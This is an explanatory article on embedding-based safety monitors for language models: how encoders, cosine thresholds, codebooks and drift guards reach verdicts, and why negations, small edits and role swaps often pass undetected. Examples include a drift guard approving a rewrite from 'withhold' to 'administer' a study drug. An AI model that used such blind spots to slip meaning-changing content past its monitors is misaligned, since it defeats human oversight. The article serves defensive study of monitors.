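# What embedding-based safety monitors miss: negation, small edits, role reversals, encodings and changes of form

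## What is an embedding-distance monitor, and how does it reach a verdict?

An embedding-distance monitor is a safety filter that converts each text it checks into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It raises an alarm when that embedding is too close to those of known harmful texts, or too far from those of the texts its operator expects. Operators place these monitors around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A monitor may check users' prompts, the model's answers, or the documents and tool outputs that pass through an agent (a language model that takes actions such as running code). Typical targets include requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model drop its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model processes).

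An embedding-distance monitor reaches its verdict by computing one number, a similarity between embeddings, and comparing it with a threshold. It has no rules about weapons or passwords, and no step that works out what the writer is asking for. A difference between two texts changes the verdict only if it moves the similarity across the threshold, so which differences the monitor can detect depends on how that similarity is computed.

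### From text to vector

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one embedding. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neural network, nearly always a transformer, then computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Each token's vector takes in information from other tokens, so that "charge" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about batteries and in one about a court case. Finally the encoder merges the token vectors into a single vector, a step that engineers call pooling. The simplest version, mean pooling, takes the average. For token vectors h₁ to hₙ, the embedding is

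e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

*EmbeddingGemma* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent Google encoder built this way. It has 308 million parameters, which is small compared with the language models it might guard. Its 24 layers produce 768 numbers for each token. Mean pooling averages these across all the tokens, and two further learned steps expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. The output is 768 numbers whether the input is a one-line request or a page of instructions.

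Encoders differ in how they pool token vectors into the one vector that represents the whole text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as a weighted sum of the token vectors, x = Σ αᵢxᵢ. Mean pooling gives every token the weight 1/n. First-token pooling puts all the weight on a special marker at the start of the text, whose vector carries information from the rest. Last-token pooling puts all the weight on the final token, which suits encoders built from text-generating models, because in those only the last token has the whole text before it. Mean pooling had the best average score when Vera and colleagues compared the options, but BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder used in more than one safety monitor, takes the first-token vector, according to *M3-Embedding* (2024).

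Developers train these encoders mostly on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a title and its article. Training moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of unpaired texts farther apart.

### From vectors to a verdict

Most systems scale every embedding to length 1 before comparing anything, by dividing the vector by its own length. Only its direction remains. The usual measure of closeness is then cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

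cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. When both vectors have length 1, the cosine is u·v.

Three numbers are enough to follow a case by hand. Suppose a known harmful text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Their average is (2, 1.5, 0), which has length 2.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives the embedding c = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The operator stores c. Two new texts arrive, with embeddings u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

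- u·c = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.96
- v·c = 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.36

With a threshold of 0.66 the monitor flags u and passes v.

The monitor flags u because it is close to c, whose text counts as harmful because a person put it in the collection. No step checks whether the text behind u is itself harmful, so the monitor would also flag a news report about the crime that c's text asks for help with, if the report's embedding were just as close to c.

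Some systems use a distance, where a larger value means the texts are further apart. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so u is 0.04 from c and v is 0.64 from c. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, which gives 0.08 for u and 1.28 for v. All these scales rank texts by closeness in the same order, so switching between them does not change what a monitor can detect.

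### Four designs

The example above is a small codebook monitor. A codebook is a stored set of embeddings of known harmful texts, and the score of a new text x is its similarity to the nearest entry:

s(x) = max over c in the codebook of f(x)·c

where f(x) is the scaled embedding of x. The monitor raises an alarm when s(x) is at or above a threshold τ. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out the practical recipe: collect attack prompts from public repositories, research datasets and staged attacks, embed them all with one encoder, store them with threat labels, and add new attacks as they come to light. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, filled theirs with 13,811 English prompts and used 0.66 as a common threshold across languages. Because the score is a maximum, a new entry can raise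 it but never lower it. A larger codebook therefore catches at least as many attacks at the same threshold, and flags at least as many harmless texts.

A drift monitor instead raises an alarm when new text lies too far from reference texts that describe the expected task or persona, which the operator has embedded. The reference set can also include examples of bad behaviour. The monitor that Wang (2026) describes in *Nautilus Compass*, for example, subtracts average similarity to bad examples from average similarity to good ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a version for agents that uses a fixed encoder to embed the reasoning steps an agent writes before each action, then checks for a shift in their distribution. It treats a large, sustained shift only as a reason for human review, and does not treat a steady reading as a guarantee that the agent's hidden reasoning is sound.

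A third group of monitors compares two versions of one text. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a production guard that checks whether a rewritten instruction still matches the original. The guard computes 1 minus the cosine and fires when the result exceeds 0.4, so every rewrite with a cosine above 0.60 passes. The same comparison runs in ordinary quality checks, including some in LlamaIndex and LangChain, two widely used toolkits for building applications on language models.

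| Component | Cosine threshold | What the threshold decides |
|---|---|---|
| Production drift guard | 0.60 | whether a rewrite is still the same instruction |
| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.80 | whether an answer is correct |
| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | whether a document is redundant |
| Semantic cache | 0.80 | whether a stored answer may serve a new question |

Frias also read the code at 11 places found by a keyword search. Nine contained a real cosine gate, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. Some spread is reasonable, since encoders distribute their scores differently and the thresholds serve different decisions. But one of these tools accepts an answer with a cosine of 0.90 as correct, while another treats a document with the same score as distinct, so it is hard to read any fixed value as the point where two texts mean the same thing.

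When an encoder places a harmful text and a harmless one close together, the kind of error a monitor makes depends on whether closeness triggers an alarm or approval. A codebook monitor raises an alarm when texts are close, so it flags the harmless one by mistake. A guard that compares versions approves a rewrite that is close to the original, so it lets a harmful rewrite through.

The last design trains a classifier on the embedding. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, embed each prompt and feed the result to one of seven standard classifiers. The simplest, logistic regression, gives each of the embedding's 384 numbers a learned weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

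p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Strictly speaking, a classifier trained on embeddings is not a distance monitor, though people often group it with them. Cosine similarity treats all directions in the space alike. A classifier learns from labelled examples which directions go with harm, and can put a large weight on a direction along which texts barely differ. Take a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b′ = (0.6, 0.79, 0.12). Their cosine is 0.99, and against the stored c they score 0.96 and 0.95, so no sensible threshold would separate them. A classifier with the weights (0, 0, 100) and the constant −6 gives them harm probabilities of 0.002 and 0.998. So when a distance monitor misses a difference, the embedding may still contain it. A classifier of this kind can detect the difference unless the two texts receive the same embedding or the difference moves embeddings in no consistent direction.

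Operators can also combine designs. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses a trained input classifier, a drift check with a threshold at cosine distance 0.40, a check at cosine 0.85 for answers that leak the operator's confidential instructions, and a separate moderation model. Its developers calibrated the drift threshold on 200 pairs of harmless responses, a small sample for setting a strict limit on false alarms, since two pairs already make up 1% of it.

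### How to measure a monitor

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both, so judging a monitor requires both. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. One from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts, but it caught none of the plainly harmful requests and 8% of the indirect injections.

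Researchers often prefer to summarize performance with AUC (also written AUROC), which needs no threshold. AUC is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It is convenient for comparing encoders, but it compares harmful and harmless texts one to one, while almost all live traffic is harmless.

The missing ingredient is the base rate, the share of texts that are actually harmful. It determines precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With a base rate π, *PreAct-Bench* (2026) writes precision as

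precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that screens 100,000 interactions with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate (written in the paper as 1 minus the specificity). If 1% of the interactions are attacks, the defence stops 900 of them and interrupts 990 harmless interactions, so its precision is 47.6%. If 0.1% are attacks, it stops 90 and interrupts 999 harmless interactions, and precision falls to 8.3%. Restoring precision to about 47% at the lower base rate requires a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate, to 0.1%. The underlying detector's AUC is the same in all three cases.

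A monitor that checks ten million texts a day with a 1% false-positive rate raises roughly 100,000 false alarms. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, reading them all takes more than 3,000 hours each day. The logistic regression in Reflex-Guard has a false-positive rate of 5.4% at its default threshold, with 94.7% recall on the test set. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2 in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

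The figure to look for is therefore recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, commonly 1%. AUC can hide poor recall at that rate because it is the area under the whole curve of recall against false-positive rate, from 0 to 100%. The part below 1%, where a large service has to operate, contributes at most 0.01 to the total, so a monitor's recall could fall to zero there with little change in its AUC.

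A monitor with a high AUC can still miss most of its targets or raise mostly false alerts. Alanova and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.83 on one English benchmark, but recall was 25.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. Monitors that don't rely on embeddings can have the same problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor that draws partly on a language model's internal activations. It had an AUC of 0.957 but caught 64% of its targets when false alarms were limited to 5%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. When 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts were correct.

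The harmless texts in a test matter as much as the harmful ones. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text lengths and position in the conversation were enough by themselves for an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test of prompt-injection detectors. A high score on such a test may reflect how its builders assembled it. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, recommend judging a detector on both how well it ranks texts and its decisions under a strict limit on false alarms, because a filter that blocks too much legitimate traffic is unusable even if it ranks texts well.

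### Why people use these monitors

The oldest reason to compare texts by their embeddings is speed. Before sentence encoders, the accurate way to compare two sentences was to run both through a network together, once for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. Their encoder ran once per sentence and took about 5 seconds for all 10,000, and computing the cosines took another hundredth of a second. A codebook monitor saves time in the same way, because the operator embeds the stored texts in advance and each new text needs only one run of a small model plus some multiplication.

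That run also takes little enough computation for the operator's own hardware, so prompts need not go to an outside moderation service. Ahmed and colleagues measured about 38 milliseconds per prompt for their fastest versions, compared with 255 for the moderation model Llama Guard 2. An embedding monitor needs only the text, so customers of a closed model can monitor its inputs and outputs without access to its weights or internal states. A codebook needs no training run, so an operator can store a new attack the same day they learn of it.

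The main alternatives lack some of these advantages. A guard model, such as Llama Guard, is a language model trained to classify a text as safe or unsafe. An entailment model processes two texts together and predicts whether the first implies, contradicts, or is neutral to the second. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. It adds little computation but needs access to the model.

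Embedding monitors process each text separately, which makes them fast but can make their comparisons less accurate. Reimers and Gurevych pointed out that a network that takes in both sentences at once can compare them word by word, while an encoder has to compute each sentence's embedding before any comparison begins. They tested both approaches on pairs of arguments about gun control, the death penalty and gay marriage, each time using a topic left out of training. The rank correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.57 for the base-sized network that took in both arguments together and 0.51 for the encoder of the same size.

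## Why do embeddings place different meanings close together?

An encoder embeds each text separately, so its training determines in advance which differences between texts will move their embeddings apart. Most of that training strongly pushes apart texts on different topics but does very little to separate a sentence from its negation. Texts with opposite meanings therefore often end up close together, although a small distance does not prove that the encoder has lost the difference.

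### How contrastive training works

Most current sentence encoders learn by contrastive training. Each training example consists of a text, its true partner (the positive), and some other texts that do not belong with it (the negatives). For the question "Can dogs eat grapes?" the positive might be a passage about dogs and grapes. The training software embeds all of them and computes a loss, a number that falls as the positive gets closer to the question than the negatives are. The usual loss is called InfoNCE:

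ℓ = −log [ e^(cos(x, x⁺)/T) / Σⱼ e^(cos(x, xⱼ)/T) ]

Here x is the question, x⁺ is the positive, and the sum runs over all the candidates, including the positive. T is a constant called the temperature, and a low T magnifies small differences in similarity. After each batch of examples, the software adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The other passages in a batch can serve as negatives without any extra encoding. With B questions and B passages, each question has one positive and B − 1 negatives. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) adds that larger batches generally give better encoders, because they sample the corpus more broadly. But a random batch for the grape question will contain passages on unrelated topics, such as mortgages and football, and will almost never contain both "Dogs can eat grapes" and "Dogs cannot eat grapes".

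*Giga-Embeddings* (2026), which describes a recent family of encoders, uses a temperature of 0.02. Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.80 with the question, and each of 1,000 unrelated passages has a cosine of 0.30. Relative to the positive, each unrelated passage adds e^((0.30 − 0.80)/0.02), or e^−25, to the sum. The loss is then about 0.00000001, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Adding a single denial with a cosine of 0.78 contributes e^−1, or 0.37, to the sum and raises the loss to 0.31. Training can therefore push a denial strongly away from the question, but only if the candidates include one. *RzenEmbed* (2025) describes a general problem in which easy negatives dominate a typical batch and the model uses most of its capacity on trivial distinctions.

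### Why the loss favours topic over truth

Even with unlimited data, this training would not necessarily place a sentence and its denial far apart. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced InfoNCE, proves that the best possible score for two texts estimates how often one occurs with the other, divided by how often it occurs overall. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) restates the result for two embeddings, whose dot product approaches the logarithm of that ratio plus an offset that depends on only one of the texts.

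Both answers about dogs and grapes appear with the grape question many times more often than with a random question. If that ratio is the same for both answers, their ideal embeddings u and v have the same dot product with the question's embedding. If the two answers have equal ratios with each possible partner text, then (u − v)·w = 0 for every partner embedding w. As long as the partner embeddings point in enough different directions to span the space, u and v must be identical.

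A sentence and its denial appear in mostly the same contexts, because a text's topic and vocabulary predict what it appears alongside much better than its truth does. The contexts are not identical, so in practice the embeddings differ. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) makes the same argument about sentiment. A sentence that calls a film superb and one that calls it dreadful match in topic, grammar and style, so this kind of training treats them as a nearly ideal pair.

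### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a text that resembles the query but is not a correct match. *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (2024) argues that training eventually stalls without hard negatives, and that developers should choose them deliberately. Developers usually find them by running a search and taking passages that rank high for a query but are not paired with it. Giga-Embeddings does this after a first stage with ordinary batches, giving each query a fixed group of eight candidates and taking the hard negatives from a set range of search ranks.

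Searching for negatives (passages the encoder is trained to place far from the query) finds texts on the same topic, which is better than using unrelated ones. But it will seldom find a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ in one controlled respect, such as an added "not". Some common precautions may remove the few it finds. One is to cap how similar a negative may be to the query. In the development of the Arctic Embed encoders, this worked better than using the hardest examples. Another is to mask suspected false negatives, which are passages that belong with the query although the data doesn't list them as its partner. Both precautions make sense because a large corpus contains many unlabelled paraphrases, but a denial can score as high as a paraphrase, and a filter based on similarity would discard both.

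Developers can also deliberately train on contradictions. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, used datasets in which people had written, for each sentence, one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. When they used the sentences that follow as positives, the encoder's similarities had a rank correlation of 84.9 (out of 100) with human ratings. Adding the contradictions as hard negatives raised this to 86.2. When they instead used the contradictions as positives, so that training pulled each sentence towards one that contradicts it, the encoder still scored 77.6. That score should have been far lower if the test depended much on telling a claim from its contradiction. Probably the other sentences in each batch still taught the encoder to separate topics, and topic is most of what the test measures.

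More recent methods generate such negatives automatically. *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) prompts a language model to contradict or alter one or two details of a sentence while keeping its structure. *SDA* (2022) adds a negated copy of every training sentence but relaxes the loss for it, on the grounds that a negated sentence should not end up as far away as an irrelevant one. That is reasonable for a search engine, because someone who asks whether dogs can eat grapes needs a page explaining that they can't. As *AugCSE* (2022) points out, sentences with opposite meanings still discuss similar topics. But a safety monitor needs such sentences to be far apart, and most encoders aren't built to separate them.

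### Why a cosine of 0.96 means little by itself

InfoNCE depends only on differences between similarities. Adding 0.5 to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. Training therefore doesn't determine what score two unrelated texts should get. It also doesn't require wide gaps between scores when the temperature is low. At T = 0.01, a positive whose cosine is 0.1 higher than a negative's gets about 22,000 times the weight.

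Many encoders do give high scores to unrelated texts. Researchers call this anisotropy: the embeddings crowd into one part of the space instead of pointing evenly in all directions. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured it in 19 models, including these four:

| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
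|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |

GPT-2 is a plain language model without contrastive training, and the other three models in the table are sentence encoders. In GPT-2, one coordinate holds so much of the variance that nearly all pairs have high cosine similarity. E5-large spreads its variance well, but its embeddings share a component. For vectors of length 1, the mean cosine of random pairs is the squared length of the average embedding, so E5-large's average embedding has a length of about 0.83. A shared component mainly raises the baseline similarity, so the ranking of pairs can still be good.

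Dominant directions distort cosine similarity more. When Parupudi removed the top ten directions from the nine most affected models, the mean rank correlation between cosine similarity and the datasets' labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. On the ten well-spread models, the same step lowered the correlation by 0.014 because their leading directions carried useful information.

The same threshold can therefore be strict with one encoder and loose with another. The drift guard that Frias audited approves any rewrite with a cosine above 0.60. If it ran on E5-large, it would approve the average pair of unrelated sentences. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs about equally well. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with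 one encoder and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base and 84.5% with gte-base.

To interpret a score of 0.96, then, one needs to know what the same encoder gives to paraphrases and to unrelated texts. *The Sound of Absence* (2026), a study of encoders that match text with audio, places a score on that scale with a simple formula:

normalized score = (score − unrelated score) / (paraphrase score − unrelated score)

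Normalizing cosine similarity sets the average for unrelated texts to 0 and the average for paraphrases to 1. Suppose an edited sentence has a cosine of 0.96 with the original. On an encoder where unrelated texts average 0.02 and paraphrases 0.90, the normalized score is 1.07, so the edited sentence is closer to the original than a typical paraphrase is. On an encoder where unrelated texts average 0.93 and paraphrases 0.99, the normalized score is 0.5, halfway between unrelated texts and paraphrases.

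Tacheny's remedy is to convert each encoder's cosines to the human rating scale with an increasing function fitted on rated pairs. At a converted threshold of 0.8, between 79% and 86% of accepted pairs were truly similar across encoders, compared with 29% to 73% for raw cosines. This makes thresholds easier to transfer, though the converted values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. The conversion can't remove a blind spot, because an increasing function will never move a denial that scores above a paraphrase to below it.

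### When no threshold can work

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, turns the comparison with paraphrases into a test for a single text. Take a text x, a list of harmless rewordings of it, and a list of edits that change its meaning. Then define

- R_inv² as the largest squared distance from x to any harmless rewording
- R_sig² as the smallest squared distance from x to any edit that changes the meaning

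The selective-sensitivity gap is R_sig² − R_inv². It is positive when every change of meaning is embedded farther from x than every rewording. Both terms are needed because an encoder that gave all texts the same embedding would have a perfect R_inv² of 0, but its R_sig² would also be 0.

If the gap is zero or negative, no distance threshold around x separates the two lists. The nearest change of meaning is then at least as close to x as the farthest rewording, so any threshold wide enough to include that rewording also includes the change of meaning. If the gap is positive, any threshold between R_inv and R_sig separates the lists.

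For example, suppose three rewordings lie at squared distances of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30, and three harmful edits at 0.08, 0.25 and 0.60. The gap is 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22. A limit of 0.31 accepts every rewording but also two of the harmful edits. Lowering the limit to 0.07 rejects every harmful edit but also two of the rewordings.

This test is demanding because it compares the worst case on each side. One clumsy paraphrase can make the gap negative, and adding more variants to either list can shrink the gap but never widen it. A negative gap shows that some error is unavoidable, but it does not show how common errors will be. The result also depends heavily on the texts. Koomullil found a positive gap for nearly all long passages but only a minority of short questions.

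### How far a monitor's score can move

The gap concerns distances from one text. A codebook monitor compares a new text with thousands of stored embeddings, but there is a limit to how far any of those comparisons can expose a difference that a direct comparison misses.

For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so the distance between u and v is

‖u − v‖ = √(2 − 2cos(u, v))

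Now take any stored embedding c, also of length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|u·c − v·c| = |(u − v)·c| ≤ ‖u − v‖

Koomullil proves this for a query and a stored document, to guarantee that a paraphrase cannot shift a search score far. The result extends to a whole codebook. If c is the entry nearest to u, then the score of u is u·c, which is at most v·c + ‖u − v‖. The score of v is at least v·c, so u's score can exceed v's by at most ‖u − v‖. The same holds with u and v exchanged, so the two scores differ by at most the distance between u and v. This limit, the carry-over bound, is the same for a codebook of any size.

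The bound is √0.08, or 0.28, for a cosine of 0.96 and √0.02, or 0.14, for a cosine of 0.99. Suppose a harmful text has a cosine of 0.99 with a harmless one that scores 0.50 against the codebook. The harmful text can score at most 0.64, so the monitor wouldn't flag it at the threshold of 0.66 that Alanova and colleagues used. If the operator added the harmful text to the codebook, it would score 1, but the harmless text would then score at least 0.99, and the monitor would flag it too unless the threshold were higher still.

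Actual differences are usually much smaller than this bound. Two scores differ by the full distance only when c points exactly along the line from one text to the other. If c pointed in a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, the typical difference would be the distance divided by √768, which is 0.010 for a cosine of 0.96 and 0.005 for 0.99. Codebook entries are not random, so the true difference will be somewhere between these values and the bound. But the bound for a cosine of 0.96 is 0.28, which is large for an encoder like E5-large, whose scores for unrelated and identical texts are only about 0.30 apart. A cosine of 0.96 therefore does not guarantee that two texts get the same verdict.

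### Small distance and missing information

Two embeddings being close doesn't show that the encoder cannot tell the texts apart. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when encoders match text with images, a failure can lie in what the embedding contains or in how the similarity score uses it. In the paper's tests, swapping "and" for "or" in a query changed the ranking of images about as little as a trivial rephrasing did. Yet the embeddings contained a trace of such words, and "not" shifted them in a fairly consistent direction.

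Research on additive structure suggests why such traces can be both small and consistent. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, took 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as location and genre, and averaged the embeddings of sentences that shared the same combination of concepts. They then fitted one vector per concept and predicted the embedding of each held-out combination by adding its concepts' vectors. For a small sentence encoder, the cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings was 0.776, compared with 0.487 when they shuffled the labels. For the language model Llama 2 it was 0.936, but shuffled labels gave 0.815, so here too a high raw cosine is weak evidence on its own. The averaging probably makes the structure look more regular than it is in single sentences, and the predictions still left part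 of each embedding unexplained.

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 8,956 compound words. Adding the embeddings of "book" and "store" roughly predicts the embedding of "bookstore". Over the whole set, addition reached an average cosine similarity with the compound's embedding of about 0.85 for encoders from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for one from OpenAI. The best fitted model reached 0.92, 0.91 and 0.77 respectively. Made-up compounds such as "zoodough" worked about as well as real ones.

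If an embedding is roughly a sum of vectors contributed by the parts of a text, changing one part shifts the embedding by about the same vector whatever the rest of the text is about. The longer the text, the smaller this shift is relative to the whole embedding, so even a complete change to one part can leave a very high cosine. Suppose a text has n parts, each contributing a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. If one part is replaced with something entirely new, the old and new sums share n − 1 parts, so their cosine is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.96 for 25 parts and 0.99 for 100. This is a simplification, since in a transformer one changed word can alter the vectors of all the other tokens.

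A trained classifier can still detect a shift like that. A linear classifier scores an embedding u as w·u, so by the carry-over argument, its scores for u and v can differ by at most ‖w‖ × ‖u − v‖. A stored embedding has length 1, but training can make w as long as necessary. This is how the example classifier in the previous section, with a weight of 100, separated two texts whose embeddings had a cosine of 0.99.

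Moghadasi tested this for sentiment in 11 encoders released between 2021 and 2026. A linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews with up to 91.3% accuracy, yet the average cosine between reviews of the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between reviews of opposite sentiment. When the two groups are equally common, that margin equals half the squared distance between their average embeddings, so a modest distance produces a tiny margin. The most accurate encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, had a margin of 0.029, which puts its two averages about 0.24 apart. The classifier uses the distance itself, which only has to be large relative to the spread of embeddings along the direction between the averages. In this encoder, that direction held 4.3% of the total variance.

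The cosine margin alone is not conclusive, because it depends on how close together an encoder places its embeddings in general. Even for topic, which embeddings are good at, Moghadasi found margins of only 0.02 to 0.08. A ranking test is better evidence. When Moghadasi sorted reviews by their cosine to a given review, Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 64.3 out of 100 at placing those with the same sentiment first. A random order would score about 50. A small network trained on 4,000 labelled reviews raised the score to 90.3 without any change to the encoder. The embeddings were the network's only input, so they must already have contained the information about sentiment.

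On the three encoders that Moghadasi checked, however, the new embeddings' rank correlation with human ratings of general similarity was 38 to 41 points lower. Keeping the original embedding alongside the new one reduced the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points. A classifier or network of this kind also corrects only the distinction for which it has labelled examples.

Sometimes the information does seem to be missing. With Harrier-0.6B, a Microsoft encoder from 2026, linear classifiers beat always guessing the most common label by 62.9 percentage points for topic and 42.8 for subjectivity. They gained only 0.3 points for offensive language and did 1.6 points worse for hate speech. Moghadasi counts offensive language and hate speech as absent from the embedding, although a more flexible classifier or more training data might still find them. Ahmed and colleagues trained a logistic regression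 on embeddings, and it caught most harmful prompts, so results for one kind of harm may not hold for another.

An operator can check whether embeddings capture a particular distinction by training a classifier on minimal pairs and testing it on pairs about other subjects. If the classifier succeeds even though the cosine similarities barely differ, a better way of scoring the same embeddings may be enough. If the classifier fails even with plenty of examples, the monitor probably needs a different encoder or a model that reads the text directly.

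## Can the monitor see negation?

"Delete the backups" and "Do not delete the backups" are opposite instructions, but an encoder is likely to place them close together because they share a topic and most of their words. The resulting error depends on the monitor's design. If an operator has stored "Delete the backups" in a codebook of harmful instructions, a maintenance guide that tells an agent "Do not delete the backups" scores close to that entry and triggers a false alarm. Another monitor might compare an operator's instruction with a version shortened by a program. If the program drops "Do not" from "Do not delete the backups", the two versions still score as similar, and the monitor approves the change.

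Wrongly approving a rewrite is the more dangerous error. Frias gave the production drift guard 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it approved all of them. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients who report chest tightness. The guard fires only when a rewrite's cosine with the original is below 0.60. This one had a cosine of 0.9608, and the lowest among the 56 was 0.832. A better threshold would hardly have helped. Even when Frias chose it using the test rewrites themselves, the guard's average accuracy on broken and faithful rewrites was at most 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

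False alarms can also be costly, because policies, warnings and refusals often name a harmful act in order to forbid it.

Negating a long sentence can change its embedding less than changing its emphasis does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the sentence encoder SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences instead gave 0.98.

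### A test with edited sentences

To measure how often encoders make this mistake, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, built a program that changes one chosen aspect of a sentence's meaning. It works in four steps:

1. A parser converts the sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom.
2. A rule edits the graph. To negate the sentence, it attaches a "not" to one randomly chosen concept.
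3. A generator turns the edited graph back into English.
4. An entailment model compares the result with the original. The program keeps the new sentence only if the model is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other.

A foil is a text with a small edit that changes its meaning. Two people checked 200 foils and judged that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

Each test case consists of an original sentence, a true paraphrase and a foil. For example, the original "But at the moment it is a complete mystery" has the paraphrase "Currently, it remains an enigma" and the foil "But it is not a complete mystery at the moment". An encoder passes if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the foil. Triplet accuracy is the share of cases it passes, and guessing would give 50%.

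Li and colleagues tested 29 encoders. The table gives the share of cases in which the foil was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was.

| Edit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 30.96% |
| Add a negation | 29.17% |
| Swap two roles | 20.84% |
| Remove a detail | 10.33% |
| Replace a word with a broader term | 8.69% |

The low figure for broader terms is hard to interpret. "She saw an animal" follows from "She saw a snake", so a filter that keeps only contradictions discards the most ordinary examples of that edit. In ALEE, another test of edited texts, negation was the easiest edit rather than one of the hardest.

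### Why the wording of the paraphrase matters

The originals and paraphrases came from two datasets. Averaged over the 29 encoders, triplet accuracy was 92% on PAWS, whose paraphrases keep most of the original words, and 58% on the other, whose looser paraphrases were written by ChatGPT. Six encoders scored below 50% on the looser set, and the best, sentence-t5-large, reached 82%.

Li and colleagues measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The average overlap between originals and paraphrases was 0.90 in PAWS and 0.40 in the ChatGPT set. In the mystery example, the overlap with the original is 0.90 for the foil and 0.08 for the paraphrase, so an encoder that only counted shared words would rate the foil as more similar to the original.

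On PAWS, counting shared words often gives the right answer, because the paraphrase has nearly all the original's words, while the foil is produced by a parser and a generator, which can change words beyond the intended edit. A high score on PAWS is therefore weak evidence that an encoder can detect negation. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, had the best triplet accuracy on PAWS, at 97%, but only 55% on the looser paraphrases. The failure rates in the table appear to combine both datasets, so they probably understate how often encoders fail on freely worded text.

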